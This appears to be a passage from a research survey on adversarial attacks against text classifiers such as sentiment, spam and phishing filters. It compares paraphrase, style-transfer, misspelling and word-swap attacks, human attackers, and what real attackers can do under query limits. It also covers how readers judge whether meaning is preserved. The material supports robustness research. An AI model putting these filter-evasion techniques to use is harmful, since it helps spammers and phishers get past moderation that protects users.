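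The SCPN attack generates ten paraphrases of a text from randomly chosen common templates and succeeds if any of them flips the label. It needs only final labels and about eleven queries per text, because the victim model's outputs do not guide the paraphrasing. On film reviews it succeeded on 41.8% of examples, compared with 20.2% for ten outputs of plain back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back). Crowd workers agreed with the original label on 77.1% of SCPN's adversarial examples and 68.1% of back-translation's. Multiplying the success and agreement rates gives a rough yield of valid adversarial examples, 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation.

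Back-translation mostly replaced words and stayed close to the original syntax, so the comparison supports the claim that changing sentence structure finds errors that rewording misses. However, the attacked model was an older type of network with 83.1% accuracy, and plain back-translation, unlike TextFooler, does not search for damaging words.

### Paraphrasing through other languages

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, use back-translation both to write paraphrases and to judge them. Their method needs translation models in both directions. They trained their own on two million sentence pairs for Portuguese and one million for French.

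Let $P(x'|x)$ be the probability that the round trip turns $x$ into $x'$. Probabilities for different sentences are not comparable, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

The attack submits paraphrases until one flips the label or the score falls below a threshold. The threshold of 0.0008 was set from crowd workers' judgements, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still count as equivalent.

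Ribeiro and colleagues then turn successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules. Their method finds the smallest stretch of text that changed, optionally adds a neighbouring word or a part of speech, and discards rules whose results are equivalent less than 90% of the time according to the score. It then greedily picks from the remaining rules those that flip many texts not already covered. Against a film-review classifier, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of correct predictions and changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2%. Each rule is weak, but an attacker can apply it to new texts without querying the victim. Defenders can use the rules too. Retraining the classifier on altered texts cut its error rate on such texts from 12.6% to 3.4%.

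Most of these rules are word swaps, although the method started by translating whole sentences. The machine's sentiment paraphrases differed from the originals by 9 characters on average, while those written by crowd workers differed by 43. The workers had ten attempts per sentence, with immediate feedback from the classifier. In 25% of the workers' cases and 26% of the machine's, a paraphrase changed the classifier's prediction and other readers judged it equivalent to the original. The rate rose to 33% when workers chose from the machine's five best candidates.

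### Changing the style

Style transfer rewrites a text in another style, such as formal prose or verse. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains that it appeals to attackers because style is irrelevant to many classification tasks, so changing it should not affect the correct label. The earlier film review might become "Thin is the tale, yet the players shine, and I departed merry."

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) built StyleAdv, an attack based on this principle, and report in *Mind the Style of Text!* that it beats earlier methods in many respects. The attacker needs a style-transfer model but can use a ready-made one without adapting it to the victim model.

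A film review rewritten in verse can be faithful and still look suspicious, because few reviews are written that way. Fidelity isn't guaranteed either. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which studies attacks that plant hidden triggers in training data, suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's correct label.

### Rewriting sentences before words

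Lei and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their attack uses a pretrained model to generate up to 15 paraphrases of each sentence and drops those with a similarity below 0.75. It then repeatedly makes the replacement that most raises the score of the wrong class, until that score reaches 0.7 or the attack reaches its limit on replaced sentences. If it reaches the limit first, it starts replacing words.

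The word step is not black-box, because it uses the victim model's gradient to choose five influential words. It then tries combinations of substitutes for them. With 15 substitutes per word, plus the option of keeping the original, one round could involve 16⁵, or about a million, combinations before filtering. The sentence step uses only scores, because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words and the old gradient no longer lines up with the new text. Because the joint attack includes the word step, its results overstate what an attacker without gradients could achieve.

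Both steps are greedy, and Lei and colleagues work out when a greedy search is safe. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only the parts of the text in $S$. Adding parts to $S$ can't lower it, because the attacker may leave them alone. Suppose $f$ is also submodular, the diminishing-returns property from the discussion of word-level search. The best $m$ changes together then add at most $m$ times as much as the best single next change. Each greedy step closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap to the best set $S^*$, so after $m$ steps:

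$$f(S_m) \geq \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m\right] f(S^*) \geq \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) f(S^*)$$

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best possible score if extra changes never lower the score and the score is submodular, meaning that a change never adds more after other changes than it would have before them. Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network in which each filter keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the text, so a second change that activates the same filter adds less. The proof also assumes that the filter's windows don't overlap and that the output weights are not negative. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. The recurrent network they attacked in their experiments, an LSTM, had 512 hidden units, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

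In the experiments, the joint attack could replace up to 20% of words and paraphrase up to 20% of sentences, or 60% in emails. The word-only attack chose from the same substitutes and could replace up to 50% of words. The LSTM's accuracy fell as follows:

| Texts | Before attack | Joint attack | Word-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Emails | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
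| Yelp reviews | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The joint attack did better than the word-only attack on news and emails and slightly worse on Yelp reviews. Against a convolutional network, it did better on all three, cutting accuracy on news to 35.4%, compared with 70.5% for the word-only attack.

The clearest evidence of what paraphrasing adds comes from varying how much text the attack may change. With up to 10% of words replaced, the attack fooled the LSTM on only about 5% of Yelp reviews. When it could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences, success rose to almost 60%. Paraphrasing clearly gives the attacker many more ways to flip the label, but the comparison doesn't hold the amount of change constant, because rewriting 60% of sentences alters far more text than replacing 10% of words. Replacing more words can also help a great deal. Against the convolutional network, word replacement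 alone succeeded on 20.7% of Yelp reviews with a 5% limit on words replaced and 55.9% with a 20% limit.

A small check with five readers gave mixed support for fidelity. By majority vote, they assigned the correct label to all the altered Yelp reviews, 80% of the emails and half of the news items. Lei and colleagues report that readers performed similarly on the original texts, so the low figure for news may be because fake news is hard to recognise.

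### Training a paraphraser to fool the victim

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) train a paraphraser to fool a particular victim, which was not done for the paraphrasers discussed so far. They start with a paraphraser built on the language model T5 and fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. The model writes a paraphrase, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write similar text if the reward is high.

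With their settings, the reward for turning $x$ into $x'$ is:

$$r(x, x') = \max\left(0, \min\left(10,\ 35\,\delta(x, x')\left[f(x)_y - f(x')_y\right]\right)\right)$$

Here $f(x)_y$ is the victim's score for the correct label $y$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. A drop in score from 0.94 to 0.74 gives a reward of 35 × 0.20, or 7 points. The reward reaches its cap at a drop of about 0.29. A paraphrase that lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.65 therefore gets the same reward as one that lowers it to 0.05, although in a two-class task a score of 0.65 doesn't flip the label.

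A paraphrase receives no reward if it breaks any constraint. Its sentence vector must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's. Its estimated probability of contradicting the original must be below 0.2, and its estimated probability of being acceptable English must be at least 0.5, with a different language model used for each estimate. Its length must be within 30 characters of the original's, and it may not add a linking phrase such as "however" at either end.

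Training then adjusts the reward:

$$R(x, x') = r(x, x') - b(x) - 0.4\,D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(x'|x) - \log \rho(x'|x)\right]$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward for paraphrases of the same text, so the model learns to favour those that score above it. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the new model $\pi$ with the original paraphraser $\rho$, averaged over the tokens of the text. It penalises paraphrases that the original model was unlikely to generate. The penalty is mild. If fine-tuning makes each token twice as likely on average, the penalty is 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.28, while the reward can reach 10.

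At test time the model writes 48 paraphrases per text, and the attack succeeds if any of them meets the constraints and flips the label. Roth and colleagues compared it with word-level attacks under the same constraints, on short film reviews and financial news:

| Attack | Success, films | Queries, films | Success, finance | Queries, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
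| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Fine-tuned paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

The original paraphraser, decoded the same way, succeeded on only 14.5% and 11.3%. The fine-tuned model clearly beats the word-level attacks with similar query counts and comes close to the strongest word-level attack. Its figures come from its best runs, though, and results varied considerably with the random seed. The paper also reports its best results inconsistently, giving the success rates above in its tables but 61.9% and 82.0% in its text.

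The figure of 48 queries excludes training. The film-review experiment used 2,972 training texts and 367 validation texts. Writing one training paraphrase per training text and 48 evaluation paraphrases for every text could take about 163,000 queries per pass through the data, and training could last up to 100 passes. The trained model uses 928 fewer queries per text than the strongest word-level attack, which uses 976, so it would have to attack about 176 texts to save as many queries as a single pass uses. Training also took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics card. Training on this scale is manageable with a local copy of the victim, but an attacker with limited access to a remote service could not make that many queries. Prompting a general-purpose language model for paraphrases avoids the training.

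### A comparison on Bangla classifiers

Ahmed and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same five Bangla sentiment models, using four datasets. Their paraphrase attack uses a ready-trained Bangla paraphraser, and their back-translation attack goes through English. Both submit one rewritten text and need no search. The average success rates favoured the established word-level attacks:

| Attack | Type | Success rate |
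|---|---|---|
| BAE | word-level | 54.2% |
| TextFooler | word-level | 32.1% |
| Back-translation | rewriting | 21.5% |
| Paraphrase | rewriting | 15.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues' own word swap | word-level | 0.2% |

The order was the same for all five models. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting attacks having to produce fluent and faithful sentences, while BAE and TextFooler aim only to flip the label. The number of attempts is at least as plausible an explanation, since the word-level attacks test many versions and the rewriting attacks test only one. Ahmed and colleagues themselves propose generating several paraphrases and keeping the most damaging.

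The victim models had also already trained on adversarial examples. Two of the three training schemes used only paraphrases or only back-translations, which may have made the models better at resisting rewriting attacks. The near-zero result for the paper's own word swap shows how much the choice of method matters within one family of attacks. That word swap had succeeded on 26% to 31% of attempts against an earlier model without this training, compared with 13% for paraphrasing and 14% to 18% for back-translation.

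Ahmed and colleagues did not have human readers check fidelity, and some of their printed examples cast doubt on it. In one, the paraphraser turned a comment labelled negative into a sentence that ends with the Bangla for "is all right". The classifier changed its answer to positive, and this counted as a successful attack, though they acknowledge that the meaning had changed. In another, back-translation turned "extraordinary, in a word" into "it is unbelievable", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to neutral. They consider the meaning intact, but neutral is a defensible answer without the surrounding conversation.

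### Whether paraphrases are faithful by definition

A paraphrase keeps the meaning by definition, but paraphrasing systems don't always produce one. Crowd workers rated 100 SCPN outputs that had passed its filters and judged 18.3% not to be paraphrases. SCPN once turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question about getting a good burglar. Automatic equivalence scores can also be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues asked experts to review 20 rules for sentiment and 20 for questions about images, all of which had passed the 90% filter. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the sentiment rules and 8.7 of the image-question rules.

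Selecting the outputs that fool a classifier can make these errors far more common. Let $e$ be the share of paraphrases that change the correct label, $a$ the chance that the victim changes its answer on a faithful paraphrase, and $b$ the chance that it does so on an unfaithful one. The share of flips that are unfaithful is:

$$\frac{e\,b}{e\,b + (1 - e)\,a}$$

Suppose 5% of a paraphraser's outputs are unfaithful, meaning that they change the correct label. The victim changes its answer on 10% of the faithful paraphrases, which is a mistake, and on 80% of the unfaithful ones, which is usually correct. Out of 1,000 paraphrases, the victim changes its answer on 95 faithful and 40 unfaithful ones, so 30% of the apparent successes are the paraphraser's errors. If the defender makes the victim more robust, so that it changes its answer on 2% of the faithful paraphrases but still on 80% of the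 unfaithful ones, that share rises to 68%, although the paraphraser is no worse.

Training a paraphraser on its successes can even teach it to make such errors. Roth and colleagues found that their model added telephone numbers, cut sentences short and repeated words. It also turned criticism into praise by dropping "fails to" from a review that said a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". They added constraints against some of these changes, but acknowledge that some bad examples still get through. In a later test on a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the model changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", a one-word swap that arguably changes the correct label.

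Three of the paper's co-authors checked examples from 41 financial news items without knowing which attack had produced them. They found that the correct label survived in 59% of the fine-tuned model's examples, 50% of those from the strongest word-level attack and 100% of those from the original paraphraser. The last figure comes from only 18 items, which all three attacks could flip, so those items may have been easier. It still suggests that optimising for flips changed the correct label more often than selecting them did. With the decoding method used for this check, the fine-tuned model succeeded on about 80% of test items. An attacker who picked one flip at random for each item would get a label-preserving example for roughly 47% of items with the fine-tuned model, 46% with the word-level attack and 11% to 21% with the original paraphraser.

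## The case for judging attacks by what an ordinary attacker can do

Supporters of a third view think that whether an attack swaps words or rewrites sentences matters less than whether anyone outside a laboratory would use it. A spammer wants a message to reach its readers and will use the easiest way past the filter. If one misspelled word is enough, the success rate of an attack that tests hundreds of synonyms is a poor measure of the danger. They therefore judge an attack first by the effort it takes, and ask only for as much fidelity as the attacker's purpose requires.

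In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that the problem arises because most papers mix together different uses of adversarial texts: exposing security weaknesses, evaluating models, explaining their behaviour and producing extra training data. For security work, they want researchers to test attacks on security tasks and start from the goals of real attackers. They released Advbench, a collection of suitable datasets, and a simple heuristic rule-based attack that they consider more practical than earlier methods.

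The argument about ordinary attackers counts against claims of danger much more than against the use of attacks to measure robustness. A researcher who is not studying security but wants to know whether a classifier treats "superb" and "excellent" alike can learn something from synonym swaps, even if no spammer ever makes one. A LessWrong post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, separates research problems from real-world threats and suggests that some researchers may present research problems as threats because they think reviewers expect it.

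### Evidence from working systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of this view. It grew out of a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found evasion techniques known for decades.

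Neither search could have found an attack that worked perfectly, because one covered only phishing pages the detector was uncertain about and the other covered only incidents that someone had noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their conference slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered that they could not yet prove it either way. Gradients are irrelevant to most of the attacks compared here.

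Their points about whole systems and costs apply more directly to black-box attacks. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated probing, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final result draws on several layers and is not immediate, whereas TextFooler assumes that the victim model immediately returns a score for every version of a text it receives. An attacker facing Facebook's system might not know which layer had blocked a text.

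Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Counting labour can change how attacks rank. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team and the third-placed team both relied only on their own expertise. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

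### How many queries real systems allow

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. According to their answers, an outsider could attempt a white-box attack on 4.1% of the systems and a black-box attack on 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the needs of eleven published black-box attacks:

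| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks were designed for query counts that few systems set as their limit. They are still useful, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems with no limit. TextFooler's average of 166 queries on short film reviews would fit within the limits of between 24% and 29% of the systems, and an attack that needs about a dozen could work on up to 44%. A low query count is therefore an advantage, but a smaller one than it first appears from the table.

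The survey covers AI systems of every kind, from cars to healthcare, so the percentages for text filters could be quite different. Attackers can also get around limits. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) points out that spammers already use botnets, networks of hijacked computers, to work at scale and avoid bans on their addresses.

### People in place of algorithms

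If real attackers guess, it matters how well people guess. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a film-review classifier that was built on the language model RoBERTa and had 93.8% accuracy. After three practice tasks, each worker received four reviews and tried to flip the label by replacing single words, without adding or deleting any, while keeping the meaning and the grammar. The interface coloured each word by its influence on the classifier and showed after every attempt how the prediction had changed. Workers had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

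Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, the version of BAE that only replaces words, a genetic algorithm, and SememePSO. SememePSO chooses substitutes that share units of meaning with the original word and searches with a population of altered texts. Crowdworkers who had not taken part in the attacks, usually three or four per text, rated sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5.

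| Attacker | Labels flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Flipped and kept | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. The last two columns are averages over the flips that kept the sentiment, and a negative loss means raters found the altered reviews slightly more natural than the originals.

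Crowdworkers flipped more labels than two of the algorithms did, but they preserved the sentiment less often than any of the algorithms. They preserved it in 90% of their failed attempts, so many of their successes may have come from changing the opinion, in which case the classifier's new label was correct. The instruction to preserve meaning made the task much harder. In a practice task without it, crowdworkers flipped the labels of 86% of the reviews. Language-processing researchers also tried the full task and succeeded less often than the crowdworkers.

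The successful human-written texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm. They had more grammatical errors than the originals in 34.7% of cases, less often than for TextFooler (56.5%) and BAE (92.4%) but more often than for SememePSO (22.4%).

TextFooler's high figure of 93% describes the sentiment of whole reviews, not individual sentences. In one example, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", reversing the sentence's meaning. Raters still judged the review very negative, presumably because the rest of it was. A reversal like this can leave the overall sentiment of a long review unchanged, but not that of a one-sentence review.

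The figure of 10.9 queries needs adjusting too, because it leaves out the queries the interface used to work out each word's influence. At about one query per word, those would bring the total for a 200-word review to roughly 211, not far below BAE's 293. Mozes and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates directly, because nobody can ask a person to make thousands of attempts. The experiment did not test how the algorithms would do with only a dozen queries.

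Counting labour changes the comparison again. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews, though times varied enormously. Each received $12.40 for the whole session, or about $533 for all 43. Together they produced around 48 reviews with a flipped label and the original sentiment, at roughly $11 each. TextFooler needed 515 queries for one such review. People needed fewer, but hiring them would be cheaper only if each query cost more than about two cents, or if the victim blocked the attacker long before 500 queries.

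### Combining people and algorithms

Algorithms are good at finding the word that matters, and people are good at finding a sensible replacement. You and Lowd built an interface to combine the two, with BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary-like database WordNet. It offers four ways of working:

- *Auto*: the algorithm writes the adversarial example alone.
- *Manual*: a person writes it and sees only the victim's prediction.
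- *Select*: the algorithm proposes important words and substitutes, and a person chooses among them or types another, for up to five words.
- *Saliency*: a person edits freely while the interface highlights the words with the most influence.

One example shows how the combination should work. A positive review mentioned "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". PWWS correctly identified "Blue" as a word worth changing, but replaced it with a synonym for "sad", producing "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer". A person changed the phrase to "Pabst cheap beer", which also flipped the label. The new phrase is normal English and leaves the review favourable, though "cheap" adds a judgement about the beer.

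In a pilot with 532 examples based on short film reviews, You and Lowd found that unaided people had the lowest success rate. With help from an algorithm, people succeeded almost as often as the fully automatic attacks, used fewer queries, and produced texts rated higher for grammar and plausibility. The evidence is weak, because You and Lowd wrote and rated the examples themselves. They had planned a study with about 54 participants but had not yet run it. Still, real spammers plausibly divide the work between person and software in a similar way. You and Lowd note that a typical spammer already produces many versions of a message with semi-automatic tools, including "text spinners" that reword it.

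### Misspelled words

People who can edit a text freely seldom look for synonyms. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, gave 265 crowdworkers a spam or phishing email and asked them to get it past a filter while staying close to the original. Workers had 20 submissions per task and learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if not, how close it was to the original. They earned $1 to $5, depending on their best score. This is a hard-label attack limited to 20 queries, and it is closer to a spammer's position than a test with word-by-word influence scores.

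Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while substitutions of one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these were accidental, since many ordinary words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings not in the dictionary, which Ke and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate misspelling. People rarely used synonyms even though they had a reason to, since one of the two scoring rules did not penalise synonyms at all.

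The filter blocked 77% of submissions. In a second version of the experiment, it reversed its answer at random 10% of the time and blocked 82%. Random reversals should let more spam through, so the participants must have been submitting worse emails. If the unreversed filter would have blocked a share $f$ of them, then:

$$0.9f + 0.1(1 - f) = 0.82$$

This gives $f = 0.90$. A little unreliable feedback was enough to stop many people from learning how the filter worked.

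The filter was simple and judged an email by which of 500 words it contained. Misspelling one of those words had the same effect as deleting it, which probably made misspelling more attractive than it would be against a modern classifier. No recipients read the altered emails, so the experiment did not test whether they would still have fooled or persuaded anyone.

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested misspellings on a modern classifier. They argue that synonym search and paraphrasing are implausible on social media, because a user would need dictionaries or word vectors and either inside knowledge of the model or unrestricted access to its predictions. Someone trying to get a banned name past a filter is more likely to write "Hilter" or put underscores between the letters. The human experiments partly contradict this, since the workers in Mozes and colleagues' study found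 synonyms without dictionaries or word vectors, although they could see the classifier's live predictions, which social media users normally can't.

Zéroe, Eger and Benz's benchmark, includes ten ways of damaging words, and readers can mostly work out the originals. The attacks can shuffle letters, insert symbols, drop vowels or final letters, run words together, imitate typing errors, spell words by sound, or replace letters with similar-looking ones. The attacker chooses words at random and never queries the victim. Settings of 20%, 50% and 80% determine how many words to attack and, for some methods, how many characters within them.

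RoBERTa did worse under all of these attacks. On toxic comments, Eger and Benz measure its performance by how reliably it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Inserting symbols reduced this score by 30% of its original value at the highest setting, but had a fairly small effect at lower settings. Spelling words by sound reduced it by at most about 10%. Across three tasks, inserted symbols and lookalike letters did the most damage, partly because RoBERTa splits unfamiliar strings into many small pieces. This can push the text past the model's maximum length, so the end is cut off.

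The first objection appears in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), which argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words, making such attacks hard to use against real systems. The point about human readers is strong where the text has to look trustworthy, as in a fake news article or a phishing email that claims to come from a bank. It is much weaker for an insult, whose author does not care if the target notices an odd spelling. Grammar checkers are a more general problem for the attacker, and Eger and Benz agree that a correction step before the classifier could probably fix many of the errors.

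The second reply is that training on misspelled texts restores much of the lost accuracy. Eger and Benz tested this for toxic comments and two other tasks, labelling parts of speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average gains, in percentage points of the original score, were:

| Task | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 12 | 9 |
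| Whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 10 |
| Parts of speech | 16 | 4 |

The results in the first column depend on the defender knowing which attack is coming, which Eger and Benz call unrealistic, and they describe the overall recovery as limited. The reply is stronger for toxic comments, where training on the other attacks recovered 29 points against lookalike letters at the highest setting. That was most of the loss, because lookalike letters did more damage than inserted symbols, which lowered the score by 30 points, and a drop to pure guessing would have been about 46. Training on the other attacks did not help with words missing their final letter. A platform that retrains its filter can therefore expect to weaken the crudest tricks on this task but not eliminate them.

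### What toolkits change

In 2016, Ke and colleagues assumed that people mostly evade filters by hand, and knew of no general-purpose tool for doing it. Several now exist, which weakens the claim that synonym search is beyond an ordinary attacker. Inventing TextFooler required knowledge of word vectors, sentence encoders and search methods, but running it through TextAttack takes only a short script that connects the victim model, names the attack and supplies the texts. The package sets the thresholds. Mozes and colleagues ran all four of their algorithms this way, in the default configurations. Dreadnode, a commercial software vendor, lists TextFooler, BAE and PWWS as ready-made functions in its documentation, along with an attack that uses typing errors. Asking a language model to reword a message takes even less preparation.

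A toolkit lets people run attacks without the skill to design them, but it does not provide access, so a user who sees only whether a post appeared still cannot run TextFooler on the filter directly. Poor results are also hard to interpret. Mozes and colleagues found that BAE flipped 43.0% of labels, while TextAttack's developers had reported 55.6% on similar reviews with a different victim model. A beginner who gets the lower figure cannot tell whether the victim is robust or the default settings don't suit it.

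Whether an attack preserved the text's meaning is the most important thing users cannot learn from TextAttack. With this software, You and Lowd produced three examples that flipped the label of a film review. BAE changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign". SememePSO replaced "a waste of de niro" with "a moor of de niro", apparently because both words can refer to empty land. PWWS turned "A refreshing Korean film" into "axerophthol review Korean film", axerophthol being an old name for vitamin A. TextAttack counts all three as successes. Morris and colleagues, who also developed TextAttack, found that two leading synonym attacks often failed to preserve meaning and that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors.

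Anyone who reads English can reject those three examples at a glance. A spammer with one message to send can too, and knowing what the message has to convey is a better guide than any similarity score. But comparing a thousand altered texts with their originals takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds a pair, and a user who doesn't read the language well cannot do it at all.

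## Do human readers accept that the meaning is unchanged?

Several teams have paid people to compare altered texts with their originals. The results matter most to supporters of word-level attacks, who argue that replacing a few words leaves the meaning intact. If readers disagree, some reported successes are cases where the change in the classifier's output was justified.

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an earlier genetic algorithm that also swaps synonyms. They sampled 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten judgements of each from online workers. The workers saw both texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic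 algorithm 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Readers' answers depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues warn that people call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so this question makes word-level attacks seem to preserve meaning better than they do.

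They then worked out how strict an attack would have to be to earn a 4. Workers rated pairs of words on whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, the team raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, which narrows the permitted angle between their vectors from 60 degrees to 26. Next they generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 at each level. They chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning survived. A grammar checker rejected any swap that introduced an error it could detect. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler but flips far fewer labels:

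| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

More than one in eight of TextFooler's flips on short reviews may have been faithful, because an average of 3.37 can include many texts that readers accepted, and strict thresholds reject some good swaps along with the bad ones. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and the new thresholds rightly prevented both. But TFAdjusted also failed on a review where TextFooler had only changed "a passable date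 film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept. The share of texts that TextFooler's search can flip faithfully is probably somewhere between the two success rates.

### Why stricter rules produce fewer flips

Let $A(\epsilon)$ be the set of altered texts whose similarity to the original is at least $\epsilon$, and let $g(x')$ be the victim's score for the wrong class. Raising the threshold to $\epsilon'$ can remove texts from the set but never add any:

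$$A(\epsilon') \subseteq A(\epsilon) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \max_{x' \in A(\epsilon')} g(x') \leq \max_{x' \in A(\epsilon)} g(x')$$

So even a search that tried every permitted text could not do better under the stricter rule. The loss of substitutes also multiplies across words. If a threshold left only five of the fifty substitutes for each content word in the review about the thin plot, the number of possible versions would fall from 17.6 billion to 6⁶, or 46,656.

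The removed swaps also tend to be the most effective. A sentiment classifier has learned, imperfectly, to respond to the writer's opinion. Replacing "superb" with "passable" is likely to lower the score for "positive" more than replacing it with "excellent", partly because "passable" is less favourable. A search for the largest drop in score therefore tends to choose words that change the meaning as far as the rules allow.

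Morris and colleagues measured the effect of each rule by removing one at a time from TFAdjusted. On short film reviews, success rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word threshold, to 28.7% without the sentence threshold and to 11.6% without the grammar check. With all the rules in place, replacing the greedy search with a genetic algorithm raised success on these reviews only to 12.0%, while queries per text rose from 27 to 4,432.

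They conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. That is reasonable for a single text, but a spammer can often choose among several messages. If each of ten messages had an independent 10.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one got through would be about 67%.

### Keeping the label but changing the meaning

The largest of these reader studies is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, who surveyed 378 people about nine word-based attacks on three collections of film and Yelp reviews. Participants first saw altered and original texts one at a time, and for each they chose a sentiment label and said whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw four altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning survived, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost")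 to 4 ("yes"). The results for six of the attacks were:

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 | 60.33% |
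| Unaltered originals | 88.78% | – | 21.43% |

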